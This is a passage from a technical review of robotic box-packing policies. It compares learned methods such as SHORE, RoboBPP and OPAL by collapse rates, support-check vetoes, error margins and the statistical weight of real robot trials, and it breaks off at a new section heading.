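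The 1 percent figure did not hold in another simulator. Shi and Majewicz Fey retrained the same method on four similar types of box, and 14 percent of its runs ended in a collapse. Their light boxes were only a fifth as dense as those in the original tests, so the simulator may not be the only reason for the difference.

### A support check on soft and rigid boxes

Shi and Majewicz Fey published these tests in November 2026 together with their own method, SHORE. They ran them in Isaac Gym, which simulates many environments in parallel on a graphics processor. The container is 25 centimeters square and 20 high, and the robot can choose among five waiting boxes. The larger of the two box sets has 60 boxes in 12 shapes, modeled on Amazon shipping cartons at about a fifth of their real size. Half the boxes are light and soft, and the rest are rigid and 50 times as dense. All 60 together would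 fill 86.6 percent of the container.

The comparison covers four methods. GOPT must place the next box in the orientation it arrives in. GOPT+, an extension that Shi and Majewicz Fey built for the comparison, can pick any of the five visible boxes and place it in any of six orientations. SHORE has the same choices and also uses a learned estimate of stability. The fourth method is the learned hard mask of Zhang and colleagues. Shi and Majewicz Fey trained each method three times with different random seeds and tested every trained policy on 50 orders. A run ended in a collapse if any box was more than 2 centimeters from its target 80 milliseconds after a release.

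| Method | Space utilization | Boxes placed, on average | Collapses per placement | Runs that ended in a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOPT | 58.8% | 41 | 0.63% | 26% |
| GOPT+ | 71.5% | 51 | 1.20% | 61% |
| Learned hard mask | 24.2% | 16 | 5.69% | 99% |
| SHORE | 73.4% | 51 | 1.03% | 53% |

GOPT, GOPT+ and SHORE all run the same fixed program, which vetoes any placement that fails GOPT's support test. Every collapse in those three rows therefore followed a placement that the check had approved. The program enforced its rule each time, but this one-step veto was not a shield because the rule covers only the support under the new box.

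A better check might have improved the results considerably, but the experiment did not include one. Gao and colleagues' bearable polygons guard against tipping but assume rigid boxes, so a veto for the boxes in this experiment would also need a rule about soft surfaces.

The boxes are also a harsher test than normal freight. The rigid ones have a density of 5,000 kilograms per cubic meter, nearly twice that of aluminum. Two household-goods cartons in RoboBPP's published sample data have calculated densities of about 350 and 540 kilograms per cubic meter. The collapse rates are therefore useful for comparing policies on the same boxes, but they don't predict how often a warehouse pallet would collapse.

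Some of the differences between methods are also uncertain. SHORE's collapse rate of 53 percent varied by about 5 points between training runs, and GOPT+'s 61 percent by about 8, so three training runs of each can't firmly establish that SHORE is safer. The order was reversed on the smaller set of 40 boxes, where GOPT+ collapsed in 5 percent of runs and filled 68.3 percent of the container, while a single trained SHORE policy collapsed in 16 percent and filled 65.7 percent.

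### Small rates per box, large rates per pallet

SHORE's failure rate looks low per placement and alarming per pallet, though both figures count the same collapses. A run has at most one collapse, so the two rates are linked by the average number of attempts:

$$f = p \times \bar{n}$$

Here *f* is the share of runs that collapse, *p* is the share of placements that cause a collapse, and *n̄* is the average number of placements attempted per run. For SHORE, 1.03 percent times 51.4 attempts gives 53 percent.

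This relation also partly explains GOPT's low collapse rate per placement. GOPT stops after about 41 boxes, usually because the next box has no permitted position in its fixed orientation. It therefore rarely fills the last, tightest part of the container, where many failures seem to happen. If every placement had the same 1.03 percent risk, even 60 placements per run would cause a collapse in only 46 percent of runs. SHORE collapsed in 53 percent with fewer placements, so its risk must rise as the stack grows. An average rate per box therefore understates the danger near the top of a tall pallet.

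For a warehouse, the rate per pallet matters more. If at most one 60-box pallet in 100 may collapse, the average risk per placement must be about one in 6,000, roughly 60 times lower than SHORE's. The 150 test runs of each method would be too few to establish such a rate, even if none had ended in a collapse.

### Pricing risk or forbidding it

SHORE treats the risk of collapse as a cost that extra volume can outweigh. One network estimates *S*, the probability that the whole stack holds after a placement. Another estimates *U*, the volume that the robot will pack from then on, including the current box, if the placement holds. Once both parts are fully trained, the value of a placement is

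$$Q(s,a) = S(s,a) \times U(s,a)$$

Suppose a cautious placement has a 99.9 percent chance of holding and would let the robot fill another 30 percent of the container, while a bolder one has a 98 percent chance and would let it fill another 33 percent. Multiplying each chance by the added fill gives 0.300 and 0.323, so the bolder placement scores higher. A mask that required a 99 percent chance of holding would forbid it.

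Shi and Majewicz Fey give several reasons for this design. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the mask acts only after the policy has chosen a box, so stability can't influence which box goes next. With a hard learned mask, the policy also never tries a placement that the mask wrongly forbids, so the mistake goes undiscovered. And if every option looks risky, SHORE takes one of the least risky, whereas a hard mask would allow no placement at all.

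These are good reasons for using probabilities during training, but they are weaker arguments against a veto on a working robot. A mask can cover every combination of box, orientation and position, as the support check in GOPT+ does, so that it also influences which box goes next. A policy can explore doubtful placements in simulation, where a collapse does no damage, and run under a veto afterwards. If the mask rules out every placement, a real robot can set the box aside or close the pallet, which is usually better than trying the least bad option.

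The stability estimate helped SHORE learn. After about 900,000 training steps, SHORE packed 73.4 percent of the container, with collapses in 53 percent of runs. The same learning method without the estimate packed 69.9 percent, with collapses in 62 percent of runs. With more training, this simpler version caught up in packed volume.

The main problem with SHORE's penalty for collapses is that it is too small for a warehouse. When a stack collapses, the robot gets no reward for the last box or afterward, but the boxes already on the pallet still count as packed. The 73.4 percent utilization therefore includes the contents of collapsed stacks. As the pallet fills, less volume remains to be packed, so the policy loses less reward if the stack collapses, while a real collapse would damage more goods.

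SHORE also can't choose to stop while any placement passes the support test, even if *S* is low everywhere. Closing the pallet instead might have prevented some of its collapses.

Suppose the container is 73 percent full and one last box would add 1 percent. Under SHORE's reward, placing the box is worth more than stopping at any chance of success. If a collapse also cost the 73 percent already packed, the box would be worth placing only if

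$$0.01\,S > 0.73\,(1 - S)$$

which requires a chance of at least 98.6 percent. Damaged goods, a blocked robot and the danger to people nearby would raise the threshold further.

A realistic price would require more accurate probabilities than SHORE's. On placements held back from training, the predicted and observed success rates differed by 4 percentage points on average. Only 37 to 66 of these roughly 4,000 placements collapsed, so the average error was larger than the collapse rate. The model was better at ranking placements by risk. Given one that collapsed and one that held, it rated the collapsed one as riskier 85 percent of the time.

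A hard veto based on written rules and known limits does not need probabilities, and it can guarantee that no placement breaks those rules. However, it also blocks some placements that would have held. Its reliability depends on the quality of its mask, as the learned hard mask's 99 percent collapse rate shows. Shi and Majewicz Fey caution that the method using that mask also differed from theirs in its network, permitted orientations and training, so the comparison does not show that soft weighting is better than hard masking in general.

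A real robot would probably work better with both a fixed program that forbids placements the rules can identify as unsafe and a learned estimate that helps the policy choose among the rest. SHORE already has this structure, but its fixed program tests too little.

### RoboBPP: adding physics, then a robot arm

In December 2025, Wang and colleagues tested 12 packing algorithms, including trained policies and fixed heuristics, at three levels of realism. At the first level, the program only checks that the boxes fit. The second adds gravity, friction and collisions, and the third adds a simulated industrial arm that must carry each box to its place. The boxes come from a maker of household goods with long runs of identical cartons, an office-supplies vendor whose cartons vary widely, and a furniture manufacturer with long boards. Each test used 30 groups of boxes.

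The results for PCT, a trained policy that chooses from a tree of candidate positions, show how much geometry alone can overstate performance:

| Boxes | Utilization, geometry only | With physics | With physics and arm | Reported collapse share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | 65.9% | 39.2% | 38.3% | 0.033 |
| Diverse | 66.8% | 50.2% | 12.6% | 0.452 |
| Long boards | 57.1% | 29.0% | 24.4% | 0.139 |

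With the varied boxes, adding the arm cut PCT's utilization by three quarters. PCT's positions mostly worked when boxes simply appeared there, but many runs went wrong once a gripper had to deliver them. DBL, the simplest method, always takes the lowest and then the leftmost position. It held up better on the same boxes, with utilization falling from 54.9 percent to 18.3 percent, which was still higher than PCT's.

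The collapse shares are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues define them as collapsed placements divided by feasible placements, but they also end a run when the stack collapses, so each run can have at most one collapsed placement. If PCT's share of 0.452 was calculated this way, the policy attempted about 2.2 placements for every collapse, and a typical run would have placed little more than one box successfully before the stack collapsed.

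That does not fit the 12.6 percent utilization. The four sample office-supply boxes on the RoboBPP website have an average volume of 0.038 cubic meters. If the simulated pallet had the same dimensions as the one in Wang and colleagues' hardware test, six or seven such boxes would give 12.6 percent utilization. The collapse rate can't be a simple share of the 30 runs either, because 13 collapses would give 0.433 and 14 would give 0.467.

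One possible explanation is that Wang and colleagues calculated the share for each run and then averaged the results. A run that failed on its first box would count as 1, and one that failed on its twentieth as 0.05, so a few early failures would raise the average sharply. They don't say whether they did this. The long-board figure is also uncertain, because their detailed results give it as 0.147. The shares can help rank algorithms on the same boxes, but 0.452 is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a placement fails, and it isn't comparable with SHORE's 1.03 percent.

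RoboBPP also does not isolate the effect of a check, because it never runs the same policy with and without one. The closest case is CDRL, a trained policy. Its collapse share was 0.256 on the varied boxes, the lowest of the 12, but 0.676 on the repetitive ones, the second highest. Wang and colleagues say in one passage that CDRL performs a fast stability analysis and in another that it has no stability estimation, so it is unclear which check, if any, was running.

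Rewarding stability during training can improve packing without making each placement safer. In tests with repetitive boxes and no arm, the reward raised the utilization of two policies, PCT from 32.4 to 37.5 percent and TAP-Net++ from 25.7 to 40.2 percent. But the boxes in TAP-Net++'s stacks ended up farther from their targets on average, 11 millimeters instead of 6, because fuller stacks are harder to keep steady. The reward lowered the utilization of a third policy, AR2L, from 36.7 to 20.1 percent.

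### OPAL: a load limit outside the mask

The mask in OPAL, the industrial packing system that Poolavaram and colleagues published in July 2026, does not enforce the load limit. Their main description is unclear on this point, but the supplementary material confirms it. In every reported configuration, the mask tests only whether the item fits and whether it passes GOPT's support test, so nothing blocks an overloaded placement.

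The training reward may do little to deter overloading. The policy loses 0.35 points for loading a box to twice its rated capacity and 0.5 for failing to place an item, so, other things being equal, it loses less by overloading a box than by leaving the order unfinished.

The software includes a stricter gate, which Poolavaram and colleagues left switched off. It would reject placements with less than 65 percent support, poor centering, an overload or a height beyond the robot's reach. But it can miss overloads, because its load test divides the weight of the new item by the capacity of each box directly beneath it and ignores what those boxes already carry. In a column of four identical boxes that each weigh 10 kilograms and can carry 15, every placement has a ratio of at most 0.67, yet the bottom box ends up carrying 30 kilograms, twice its limit. To catch this, the test would have to count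 all the weight each box in the stack carries.

On 1,500 real grocery orders, OPAL's learned policy filled an average of 49 percent of the pallet space, compared with 46 percent for a fixed scoring formula that chose from the same kind of candidates. The formula gave boxes slightly better support from below (a score of 0.88 versus 0.86) and much more contact with their neighbors (0.38 versus 0.20). The learned policy therefore gained density partly by reducing contact between boxes.

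OPAL's environment updates a height map and does not simulate forces, so it cannot show whether those stacks would stand. Poolavaram and colleagues name physical or high-fidelity tests as future work. In Isaac Gym, every GOPT, GOPT+ and SHORE stack that collapsed had passed the same support test that OPAL's mask uses, though the boxes there were much more extreme.

### Switching on a check after training

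OPAL's unused gate raises the question of whether a warehouse could add a stricter check to a finished policy without retraining it. The shielding theorem's guarantee would still hold, because it does not depend on how the policy was trained. It is less clear how much packing quality would be lost. Zhang and colleagues, Shi and Majewicz Fey, and Poolavaram and colleagues all evaluated their policies with the same kind of mask used in training, so their results don't measure this loss.

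Huang and Ontañón tested the reverse case and found that agents trained with a mask did much worse when it was removed. Adding a check should be safer than removing one, but it can still disrupt a policy. A network trained without a load limit may have learned to rely on positions that the new check forbids. It would then have to use lower-ranked placements, which could lead to stacks it rarely saw in training and trigger the fallback more often.

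The policy in OPAL was trained on boxes sorted from the largest base to the smallest. When Poolavaram and colleagues shuffled the boxes without retraining, utilization fell from 49.1 to 44.5 percent. This gives a rough indication of how sensitive a finished policy can be, although they changed the box order, not the check. They could test the check more directly by switching on the gate and recording how often it leaves no permitted placement and how much space the finished pallets use.

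### What the simulators miss

Simulation studies define a collapse in different ways, so the same stack could pass one test and fail another. Shi and Majewicz Fey look at the box that has moved farthest, while Wang and colleagues average the movement of all boxes and compare it with a threshold for the scene. If one box in a stack of 50 falls half a meter and the others don't move, the average movement is only 1 centimeter. Dexterity, which develops trailer-loading robots, reports the share of loading sequences without a structural failure and accepts small shifts and tilts.

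SHORE's 80-millisecond observation time can also be too short to detect slow tipping. A box falling freely from rest drops only about 3 centimeters in that time, and a box that starts to tip slowly would move much less than the 2-centimeter limit. The simulator checks every box again during later placements, so it would probably detect the movement then, but it would attribute the movement to the later box. If the slow tip started with the last box of a run, the test could miss it altogether.

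Different simulators can also produce different results for the same placement. Shi and Majewicz Fey replayed identical sequences in Isaac Gym and MuJoCo, another physics simulator, and the stability results matched in only 67.0 percent of cases. After they adjusted Isaac Gym's contact settings, the match rose to 94.8 percent. The remaining mismatches, about one in 19 placements, were still more frequent than the collapses under SHORE's policy, about one in 97. Shi and Majewicz Fey also found that when they repeated a placement in a copy of the same simulation, the stack sometimes collapsed even though it had not in the original run, mostly when the stack was tall.

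The largest omission for a load veto is box strength. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues and by Shi and Majewicz Fey, a stiffness setting determines how far a box yields under contact, but it does not represent a carton buckling at a measured load, softening in damp air or sagging over a week in storage. Wang and colleagues model every box as rigid, so a policy could put 200 kilograms on a carton rated for 30 and still get a perfect stability score.

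## From simulation to a real pallet: errors, margins and robot trials

On a real pallet, a correctly programmed check can still approve a placement that fails. The program may have received a wrong number, such as a box length that is off by a centimeter. Even with correct numbers, it may have no rule for the kind of failure that occurred, such as a carton wall buckling. A safety margin can compensate for a wrong number if engineers know how large the error can be, but it can't compensate for a force that the program never calculates.

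### Wrong numbers and missing physics

Reports of robot trials contain few measurements of these errors. Most of the published figures are assumptions that researchers made in a simulator, or tolerances from planning software:

| Source of error | Published figure | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Box dimensions | Rounding up to a grid of 1 or 10 cm (Zhao and colleagues) | Wrong number |
| Weight | None | Wrong number |
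| Center of mass | A fixed fraction of each dimension, with no measured value (Gao and colleagues) | Wrong number |
| Height map | 5 to 10 mm, the tolerance for level tops in planning software | Wrong number |
| Release position | Up to 5 cm for one box in five, assumed (Zhao and colleagues); a spread of 0.05 inches and 5 degrees, assumed (Zhang and colleagues) | Wrong number |
| Soft or bulging tops | Just under 10 mm of shortening when a common carton failed | Missing physics |
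| Friction | Simulator default (*Deliberate Planning of 3D Bin Packing on Packing Configuration Trees*) | Missing physics in a polygon check |
| Braking and vibration | No measured size, but 9 of 20 pallets failed in transport after passing a static check (same paper) | Missing physics |

A weight error can cause a load check to pass an overloaded carton. The bearable-polygon check doesn't use weights, so a weight error can't topple a stack that passes it.

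The assumed release errors differ widely. If Zhang and colleagues' figures are standard deviations, a typical sideways error is only 1.3 millimeters, but a 5-degree rotation moves the corners of an 8 by 6 inch box by about 11 millimeters. Shi and Majewicz Fey add no release error in their simulator.

How errors in box dimensions spread depends on where the dimensions come from. In the warehouse described in *Deliberate Planning of 3D Bin Packing on Packing Configuration Trees*, a central computer supplies them. If a supplier changes a carton and nobody updates the record, the length is wrong for every box of that product. The robot that Zhao and colleagues built for their stacking-tree tests measured each box with a depth camera, so a misreading would more likely affect one box at a time. Zhang and colleagues left sensing errors out of their trial by attaching a printed tag to each box, which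 the computer used to look up the box's size, density and softness.

### Moving the support edge inward

The polygon proof requires each box's center of mass to lie above a region that can bear weight. Suppose a box overhangs the right edge of its support. Its center of mass may be farther right than the program assumes, the robot may release the box too far right, and the edge may be farther left than the map shows.

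Let *c* be the assumed position of the center of mass and *e* the assumed position of the edge. If each error has a known limit ε, the worst case moves the center right by the first two limits and the edge left by the third. The box is certain to stand if its center is still inside the edge:

$$e - c \ \ge\ \varepsilon_{\text{center}} + \varepsilon_{\text{release}} + \varepsilon_{\text{edge}}$$

A program can therefore move the edge inward by the sum of the three limits and run the same test as before.

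For example, suppose a 400-millimeter box is supported along 240 millimeters of its length, starting from one end. Its middle is 40 millimeters inside the edge of the support, so a check without a margin accepts it. But suppose uneven contents can shift the center of mass by 40 millimeters, the robot can release the box 10 millimeters off, and the map can misplace the edge by 5 millimeters. In the worst case, these errors add up to 55 millimeters, more than the 40 available, and the box tips. The program must therefore reject the placement, but it could accept the same box with at least 255 millimeters of support.

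In two dimensions, the program moves every side of the support polygon inward. The check by Gao and colleagues already tests every possible position of the center of mass, and a limit of 10 percent would account for the 40 millimeters in this example. A program that uses this check should move the sides by only the other 15 millimeters, or it would count the same error twice.

Later boxes rely on the region the program records on top of the new box, so this region needs a margin too. The program can move each side of the new box's base inward by the release error before computing its overlap with the bearable regions below. The resulting overlap can bear weight wherever the box lands within the release error, so the proof still carries over from one box to the next.

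These margins don't grow with the height of the stack. In a column of identical boxes, each recorded region is the base of one box minus the margin, and intersecting it with the identical region below doesn't shrink it further. This requires the robot to measure every target position from the pallet. If it aligned each box with the one below, ten errors of 10 millimeters in the same direction would put the top box 100 millimeters off.

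The program also needs a limit on height differences, because a sideways margin alone doesn't rule out problems caused by errors in height. Suppose a rigid 400-millimeter box bridges two supports, each 100 millimeters wide, and one is 5 millimeters lower than the map shows. The box tilts toward the lower support by just under one degree. It doesn't fall, but the proof assumed level surfaces, and a 1.5-meter column on top would lean about 25 millimeters. If the box instead has a support under each of its four corners and one support is low, the box rocks.

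Some missing physics can become a number with a limit. For a free-standing column that moves as one block, steady braking has the same tipping effect as moving the center of mass sideways by

$$d = h\,\frac{a}{g}$$

where *h* is the height of the center of mass above the surface, *a* is the braking rate and *g* is the acceleration of gravity. If a column is 1.4 meters tall and the vehicle brakes at 1 meter per second squared, *d* is about 7 centimeters. For a single box 30 centimeters tall, it is 1.5 centimeters. A margin of this kind covers tipping under steady braking, provided the boxes don't slide. It doesn't cover the jolt of a wheel hitting a bump.

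### What the margin costs

For a box of length *L* that overhangs a straight edge, the margin sets a minimum for the supported share of the base:

$$s_{\min} = \frac{1}{2} + \delta + \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{release}} + \varepsilon_{\text{edge}}}{L}$$

Here δ is the largest error in the center of mass as a fraction of the length. With the figures from the example, an 800-millimeter box needs about 62 percent support, a 400-millimeter box 64 percent and a 200-millimeter box 68 percent. Small boxes need a larger share because the robot's errors don't shrink with the box.

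The robot trials don't isolate the effect of such a margin on space utilization, but Zhao and colleagues simulated the effect of position errors themselves. On a pallet 1 meter square, they moved one box in five by a random distance of up to 5 centimeters after placement. Utilization fell from 71.3 to 68.2 percent with a grid of 1-centimeter cells, and from 70.1 to 63.1 percent with 10-centimeter cells. The drop was larger with 10-centimeter cells because a box shifted slightly into the next cell can make that whole cell unusable.

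Rounding box sizes up to fit a grid also uses up space. A program with 10-centimeter cells has to treat a 15-centimeter box as 20 centimeters long. When Zhao and colleagues included boxes that didn't match the coarse grid, utilization was 67.0 percent with 10-centimeter cells and 70.9 percent with 1-centimeter cells. A finer grid can therefore recover some of the space that margins use up.

Small gaps between boxes can reduce how many fit on a pallet. The warehouse robot in *Deliberate Planning of 3D Bin Packing on Packing Configuration Trees* leaves 1.5 centimeters between neighboring boxes because packing is sensitive to inaccurate movements. Three 39-centimeter boxes and the two gaps between them exactly fill the 120-centimeter side of its pallet. Three 40-centimeter boxes would fit without gaps, but the gaps bring the total to 123 centimeters, so the robot can place only two along that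 side. The pallets in that warehouse reached 57.4 percent utilization with fairly large boxes, but the paper doesn't report utilization without gaps.

### Errors without a limit

The margin calculation assumes that every error has a hard limit, but engineers usually have only a set of measurements. Suppose they measure 100 releases and take the largest error as the limit. If conditions don't change, the largest error among those 100 releases and the next 40 is equally likely to come from any of the 140 releases. A pallet of 40 boxes therefore has a 40 in 140 chance (about 29 percent) of containing a release beyond the limit.

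A few extra millimeters of margin make a release error beyond the assumed limits less likely, but no number of measurements can prove that one won't happen. Such an error may not topple anything, because most boxes have room to spare and the other errors may be small, but the proof no longer covers that box. If each box has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error beyond the limits, the proof covers an entire 40-box pallet with a probability of at least 96 percent. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic and depends on the accuracy of the 1 in 1,000 estimate.

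Measuring every box can restore a hard limit for some errors. A force sensor in the robot's wrist could weigh each box and find the horizontal position of its center of mass while the arm holds it. The program could then set aside any box whose measurements fall outside the assumed range. The sensor's error would still need a limit, and loose contents might shift after the measurement.

### A collision margin that weakened the support check

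When Gao and colleagues moved their polygon check to a real arm, new boxes often hit boxes that were already on the pallet. To prevent these collisions, the team had the program treat each packed box as slightly larger than it was. Overstating a box's length is safe for avoiding collisions but dangerous for judging support, because the enlarged box seems to offer more support than the real one.

Suppose a packed box ends at 300 millimeters, but the program records the end at 310. If the center of the next box is at 305, it appears to be 5 millimeters inside the edge when it is really 5 millimeters outside. If the check includes a margin for an uncertain center of mass, the 10-millimeter error uses up part of that margin.

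Their repair tests whether a placement would still work with a slightly smaller box. The program takes the part of the height map under the new box, trims a fixed strip from its border and compares the highest points before and after trimming. If the heights differ, the box would rest only on something within that strip, and the program discards the placement. Otherwise, it computes the support polygon from the trimmed area.

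Trimming the new box's border removes false contacts at its rim, such as when a support seems to touch the box but is really a few millimeters away. As described, it does not solve the problem in the example if the height map contains the enlarged boxes, because it doesn't move an edge that runs under the middle of the new box. A more general solution would be to store two outlines of every box, an enlarged one for avoiding collisions and a reduced one for judging support.

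The trial used custom-made cardboard boxes in six sizes, with printed markers that let the camera find their position and dimensions. When a new box didn't fit, the arm could move a packed box within the stack or take it off and put it in a staging area, which held up to four boxes. The robot packed 16 boxes on a single pallet in 24 operations and filled 71.2 percent of the space, compared with an average of 80.5 percent in simulation. Gao and colleagues mention collision avoidance and unfamiliar box sizes as practical limitations, but one pallet isn't enough to tell how much of the gap came from either of them or from chance.

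### Stable at rest, unstable in transport

The robot in *Deliberate Planning of 3D Bin Packing on Packing Configuration Trees* stacked boxes of up to 30 kilograms in a warehouse that stocks 8,000 products. The pallets had no side walls, and people or automated vehicles moved them after stacking, so it was possible to test whether stacks that pass a static check stay intact during transport.

With the stacking-tree method as the final check, only 11 of 20 pallets stayed stable in transport. The method's high accuracy in earlier tests applied only to boxes at rest.

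The researchers then added a simulated trip to the check. For each placement that the policy ranks highly, a simulator moves the stack through ten random shifts of 15 to 20 centimeters and turns of up to 10 degrees. The simulated speed is 6 meters per second, or about 22 kilometers per hour. If the stack collapses, the program rejects the placement and tries another. More simulated trips for each placement gave better results:

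| Final check | Pallets that stayed stable in transport |
|---|---|
| Static check | 11 of 20 |
| 1 simulated trip | 14 of 20 |
| 2 simulated trips | 17 of 20 |
| 4 simulated trips | 19 of 20 |
| 8 simulated trips | 20 of 20 |

Simple probability explains much of the pattern. A weak stack that collapses in 30 percent of random trips survives one simulated trip 70 percent of the time, but survives eight independent trips only 6 percent of the time. A stack that collapses in 5 percent of trips still survives all eight about two times in three. The table's results for four and eight trips differ by a single pallet, which could easily be chance.

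Because the trips are random, the same placement could pass once and fail the next time. To make the check deterministic, the program would have to use the same trips every time, for example by fixing its random seed. Even then, a pass would prove only that the simulated stack survived those particular trips. According to the paper, the simulator uses default physical settings and rigid boxes, so the check can discard good placements and keep bad ones.

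With eight simulated trips, the robot later packed 6,891 boxes on 363 pallets in regular production, at about 10 seconds per box. No stack collapsed in transport, and the robot hit no boxes. The paper gives no separate figure for collapses during stacking.

The researchers trained the policy with the fast static method and added a stricter check, the simulated trips, only when the robot was working. They argue that a final check is always necessary because policies trained under stability constraints still sometimes make unstable placements. It is unclear how much the stricter check reduced space utilization, because there is no before-and-after comparison.

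### Stable placements that the arm can't reach

A position can be stable and still be out of the robot's reach, or reachable only by brushing against other boxes. Wang and Hauser therefore require a packing plan to be stable and to respect the arm's range of movement and the space around it. A collision also invalidates the shielding argument, which assumes that the stack doesn't change between moves.

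Zhang and colleagues stacked 40 boxes in simulation but only nine with a real robot, because the robot's large gripper needed larger boxes and its arm could not reach far enough to stack 40 of them.

The order of placement matters too, because a box near the robot can block the way to positions behind it. Zhao and colleagues gave their policy a small extra reward for keeping positions accessible in a straight line from the side where the arm enters. The policy learned to fill the far side first. On the real robot, the reward reduced the share of packing sequences with a collision from 35 to 2 percent when the policy had information about only the next box, and from 30 percent to zero when it had information about several. Some collisions remained in the first case because the reward makes bad placements less likely but does not forbid them. They decided against a strict far-to-near rule because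 it would have significantly reduced packing performance.

The warehouse robot in *Deliberate Planning of 3D Bin Packing on Packing Configuration Trees* vetoes placements that don't leave enough clearance for its gripper. The gripper lowers boxes from above and changes shape so that it doesn't extend past the edges of the box it is holding. Its lifting mechanism has a stroke of 40 centimeters, so the program discards any placement where a neighboring stack rises more than 40 centimeters above the top of the new box. If the top of the box would be at 20 centimeters next to a stack of 70 centimeters, the program rejects the position, even if the box would be fully supported. The rule needs only the height map and box dimensions, so it can be part of the same mask as the support rule.

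The choice of orientation can also make a box impossible to lift. At maximum suction, the gripper can hold 260 kilograms per square meter of covered surface, so a 30-kilogram box needs at least 0.115 square meters on top, about 34 by 34 centimeters, and more if the arm accelerates upward. A policy that turns such a box onto its side may leave too small a face on top for the gripper.

Simulations treat the robot's reach in different ways. Shi and Majewicz Fey list reach and collisions with the container walls among the factors that SHORE leaves out. RoboBPP plans the arm's path around the packed boxes and reports a rate of "dangerous operations", which Wang and colleagues define as grasps that take longer than a set time. A slow movement may indicate an awkward position, but the rate doesn't measure how close the arm came to the stack.

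Every rule about reach removes placements from the mask, so the robot will need its fallback more often. The fallback has to be reachable too, because the robot can't set a box aside if a tall stack blocks the arm's path to the buffer.

### Scanning the stack after each placement

*Deliberate Planning of 3D Bin Packing on Packing Configuration Trees* describes a warehouse where a second camera finds the position of each box after the robot releases it. If the box is not at its planned position, the program records the measured position and uses it for later decisions. This can also allow a smaller margin, because the error in a support edge then depends on the camera's accuracy and no longer includes the release error of the box below.

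Updating the record is not enough if the placement error leaves the box with too little margin. Suppose the 400-millimeter box from the earlier example has 260 millimeters of support. Its middle is 60 millimeters inside the edge, so it passes the check, which requires 55 millimeters. The robot then releases it 30 millimeters too far out, three times the assumed limit. The middle is now only 30 millimeters inside the edge, and because the center of mass could be 40 millimeters off, it could lie 10 millimeters past the edge.

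If the box is still standing, its center of mass must be over the support, but it may be only a millimeter from the edge. A nudge or a sagging carton could tip the box later. The program should therefore repeat the check with the box's actual position, and the robot should remove the box if the check fails.

To save time, the warehouse system calculates the next placement while the arm is still handling the current box. The camera has not yet scanned that box, so a correction could come one box too late. The program can avoid this by repeating the check after the scan and before the next release. A fast geometric check would take a negligible part of the 10-second cycle, but repeating the simulated trips would take longer.

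A scan can reveal a box that has shifted, turned or sunk, or one that is taller than recorded. It comes too late to prevent a fall if the box drops as soon as the gripper lets go. A camera above the pallet records only visible surfaces, so it can't detect a center of mass near an edge, a lower carton close to its load limit, or a box that has slipped in a covered layer without moving the boxes above it.

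A carton that sags over ten minutes will look sound in an image taken one second after placement. Another scan just before the next placement would catch some of these slow changes, especially after the robot has been waiting for a person. Nothing in the cell can detect shifts after the pallet leaves.

### How much a clean trial proves

Suppose each placement has the same independent chance *p* of failing. The chance of *n* placements without a failure is then (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

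$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a robot therefore needs about 3,000 clean placements. The approximation is too high when *n* is very small, so the table uses the exact formula:

| Trial | Check in use | Clean record | 95% upper limit on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Stacking tree | 50 sequences, about 2,450 boxes, all stable | 6% per sequence, 0.12% per box |
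| Zhang and colleagues | Learned mask | 2 sequences, 18 boxes | 15% per box |
| Gao and colleagues | Bearable polygons | 1 pallet, 24 operations | 12% per operation |
| *Deliberate Planning of 3D Bin Packing on Packing Configuration Trees*, transport | Eight simulated trips | 363 pallets | 0.8% per pallet |
| The same robot, collisions | Clearance rule and adjustable gripper | 6,891 boxes | 0.04% per box |
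| Wang and colleagues | Not specified | No count published | – |
| Shi and Majewicz Fey | Support rule and learned estimate | 4 placements shown | 53% per placement |

The first row covers sequences in which the policy had data on only the next box. Zhao and colleagues used shipping boxes of 20 to 50 centimeters and an arm that could lift 10 kilograms. The trial was impressive for its time, but its results do not rule out a collapse rate of almost 5 percent for 40-box pallets.

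The much larger warehouse trial also does not rule out failures. At a site that ships 100 pallets a day, a failure rate just under the 0.8 percent limit would mean losing a pallet on most days.

Zhang and colleagues retrained their learned mask for the real set-up, and the robot stacked all nine boxes in each of two arrival orders. A comparison policy with a support rule put a hard, heavy box on a soft one after five boxes, which they counted as an unstable placement. But they used yellow tape to mark the boxes that the robot should treat as soft, so they may have judged the placement unstable from the label alone, without any visible collapse.

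Wang and colleagues tested RoboBPP in a factory at Deli, an office-supplies manufacturer. The factory allowed them to test only PCT, the packing policy it had already received. They report that boxes which stood in the simulator also stood on the real pallet. This is the right thing to test for a safety check, because wrongly approving a placement does more harm than wrongly rejecting one. But without the number of boxes, nobody can calculate an upper limit on the rate of wrong approvals. The result also doesn't show how the benchmark's 11 other algorithms would perform, or whether placements that collapsed in simulation would have collapsed in the factory.

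The demonstration by Shi and Majewicz Fey was very short. Photographs show a small tabletop arm placing four boxes one after another. The demonstration shows that the software can control a robot, as they intended, but it provides almost no statistical evidence.

At 10 seconds per box, a test of 3,000 placements takes little more than eight hours. If one placement fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 divided by *n*, so the robot would need roughly 4,700 placements in total to keep the limit below 1 in 1,000. Showing that a 40-box pallet has a collapse risk below 1 percent would take 12,000 placements without a failure, or about 33 hours of continuous work.

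Making the test representative is harder. A box on the bare pallet can hardly fall, so if a quarter of the placements are on the bottom layer, only 2,250 of 3,000 clean placements are serious tests. Failures on the same pallet may also share a cause, such as a damp batch of cartons, in which case the placements are not independent. A new gripper, a different carton supplier or retrained software can change the failure rate, so the earlier count may no longer apply.

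Engineers can learn more from each test by choosing placements that only just pass the safety check. They could load a box so that its center of mass is at the assumed limit, release it 10 millimeters too far out and see whether it stands. If it falls, the model or at least one of the assumed limits is wrong, and the engineers have found this out with one box instead of several thousand.

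## Installed systems: company records, safety standards and accident reports

At the company's stated pace, one JD Logistics arm handles more boxes in a week than all the robot trials just described combined. Records from installed robots could therefore provide evidence about rare collapses that small trials can't. Makers have published very little of this data, mostly in press releases and on product pages.

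### What makers disclose about placement and vetoes

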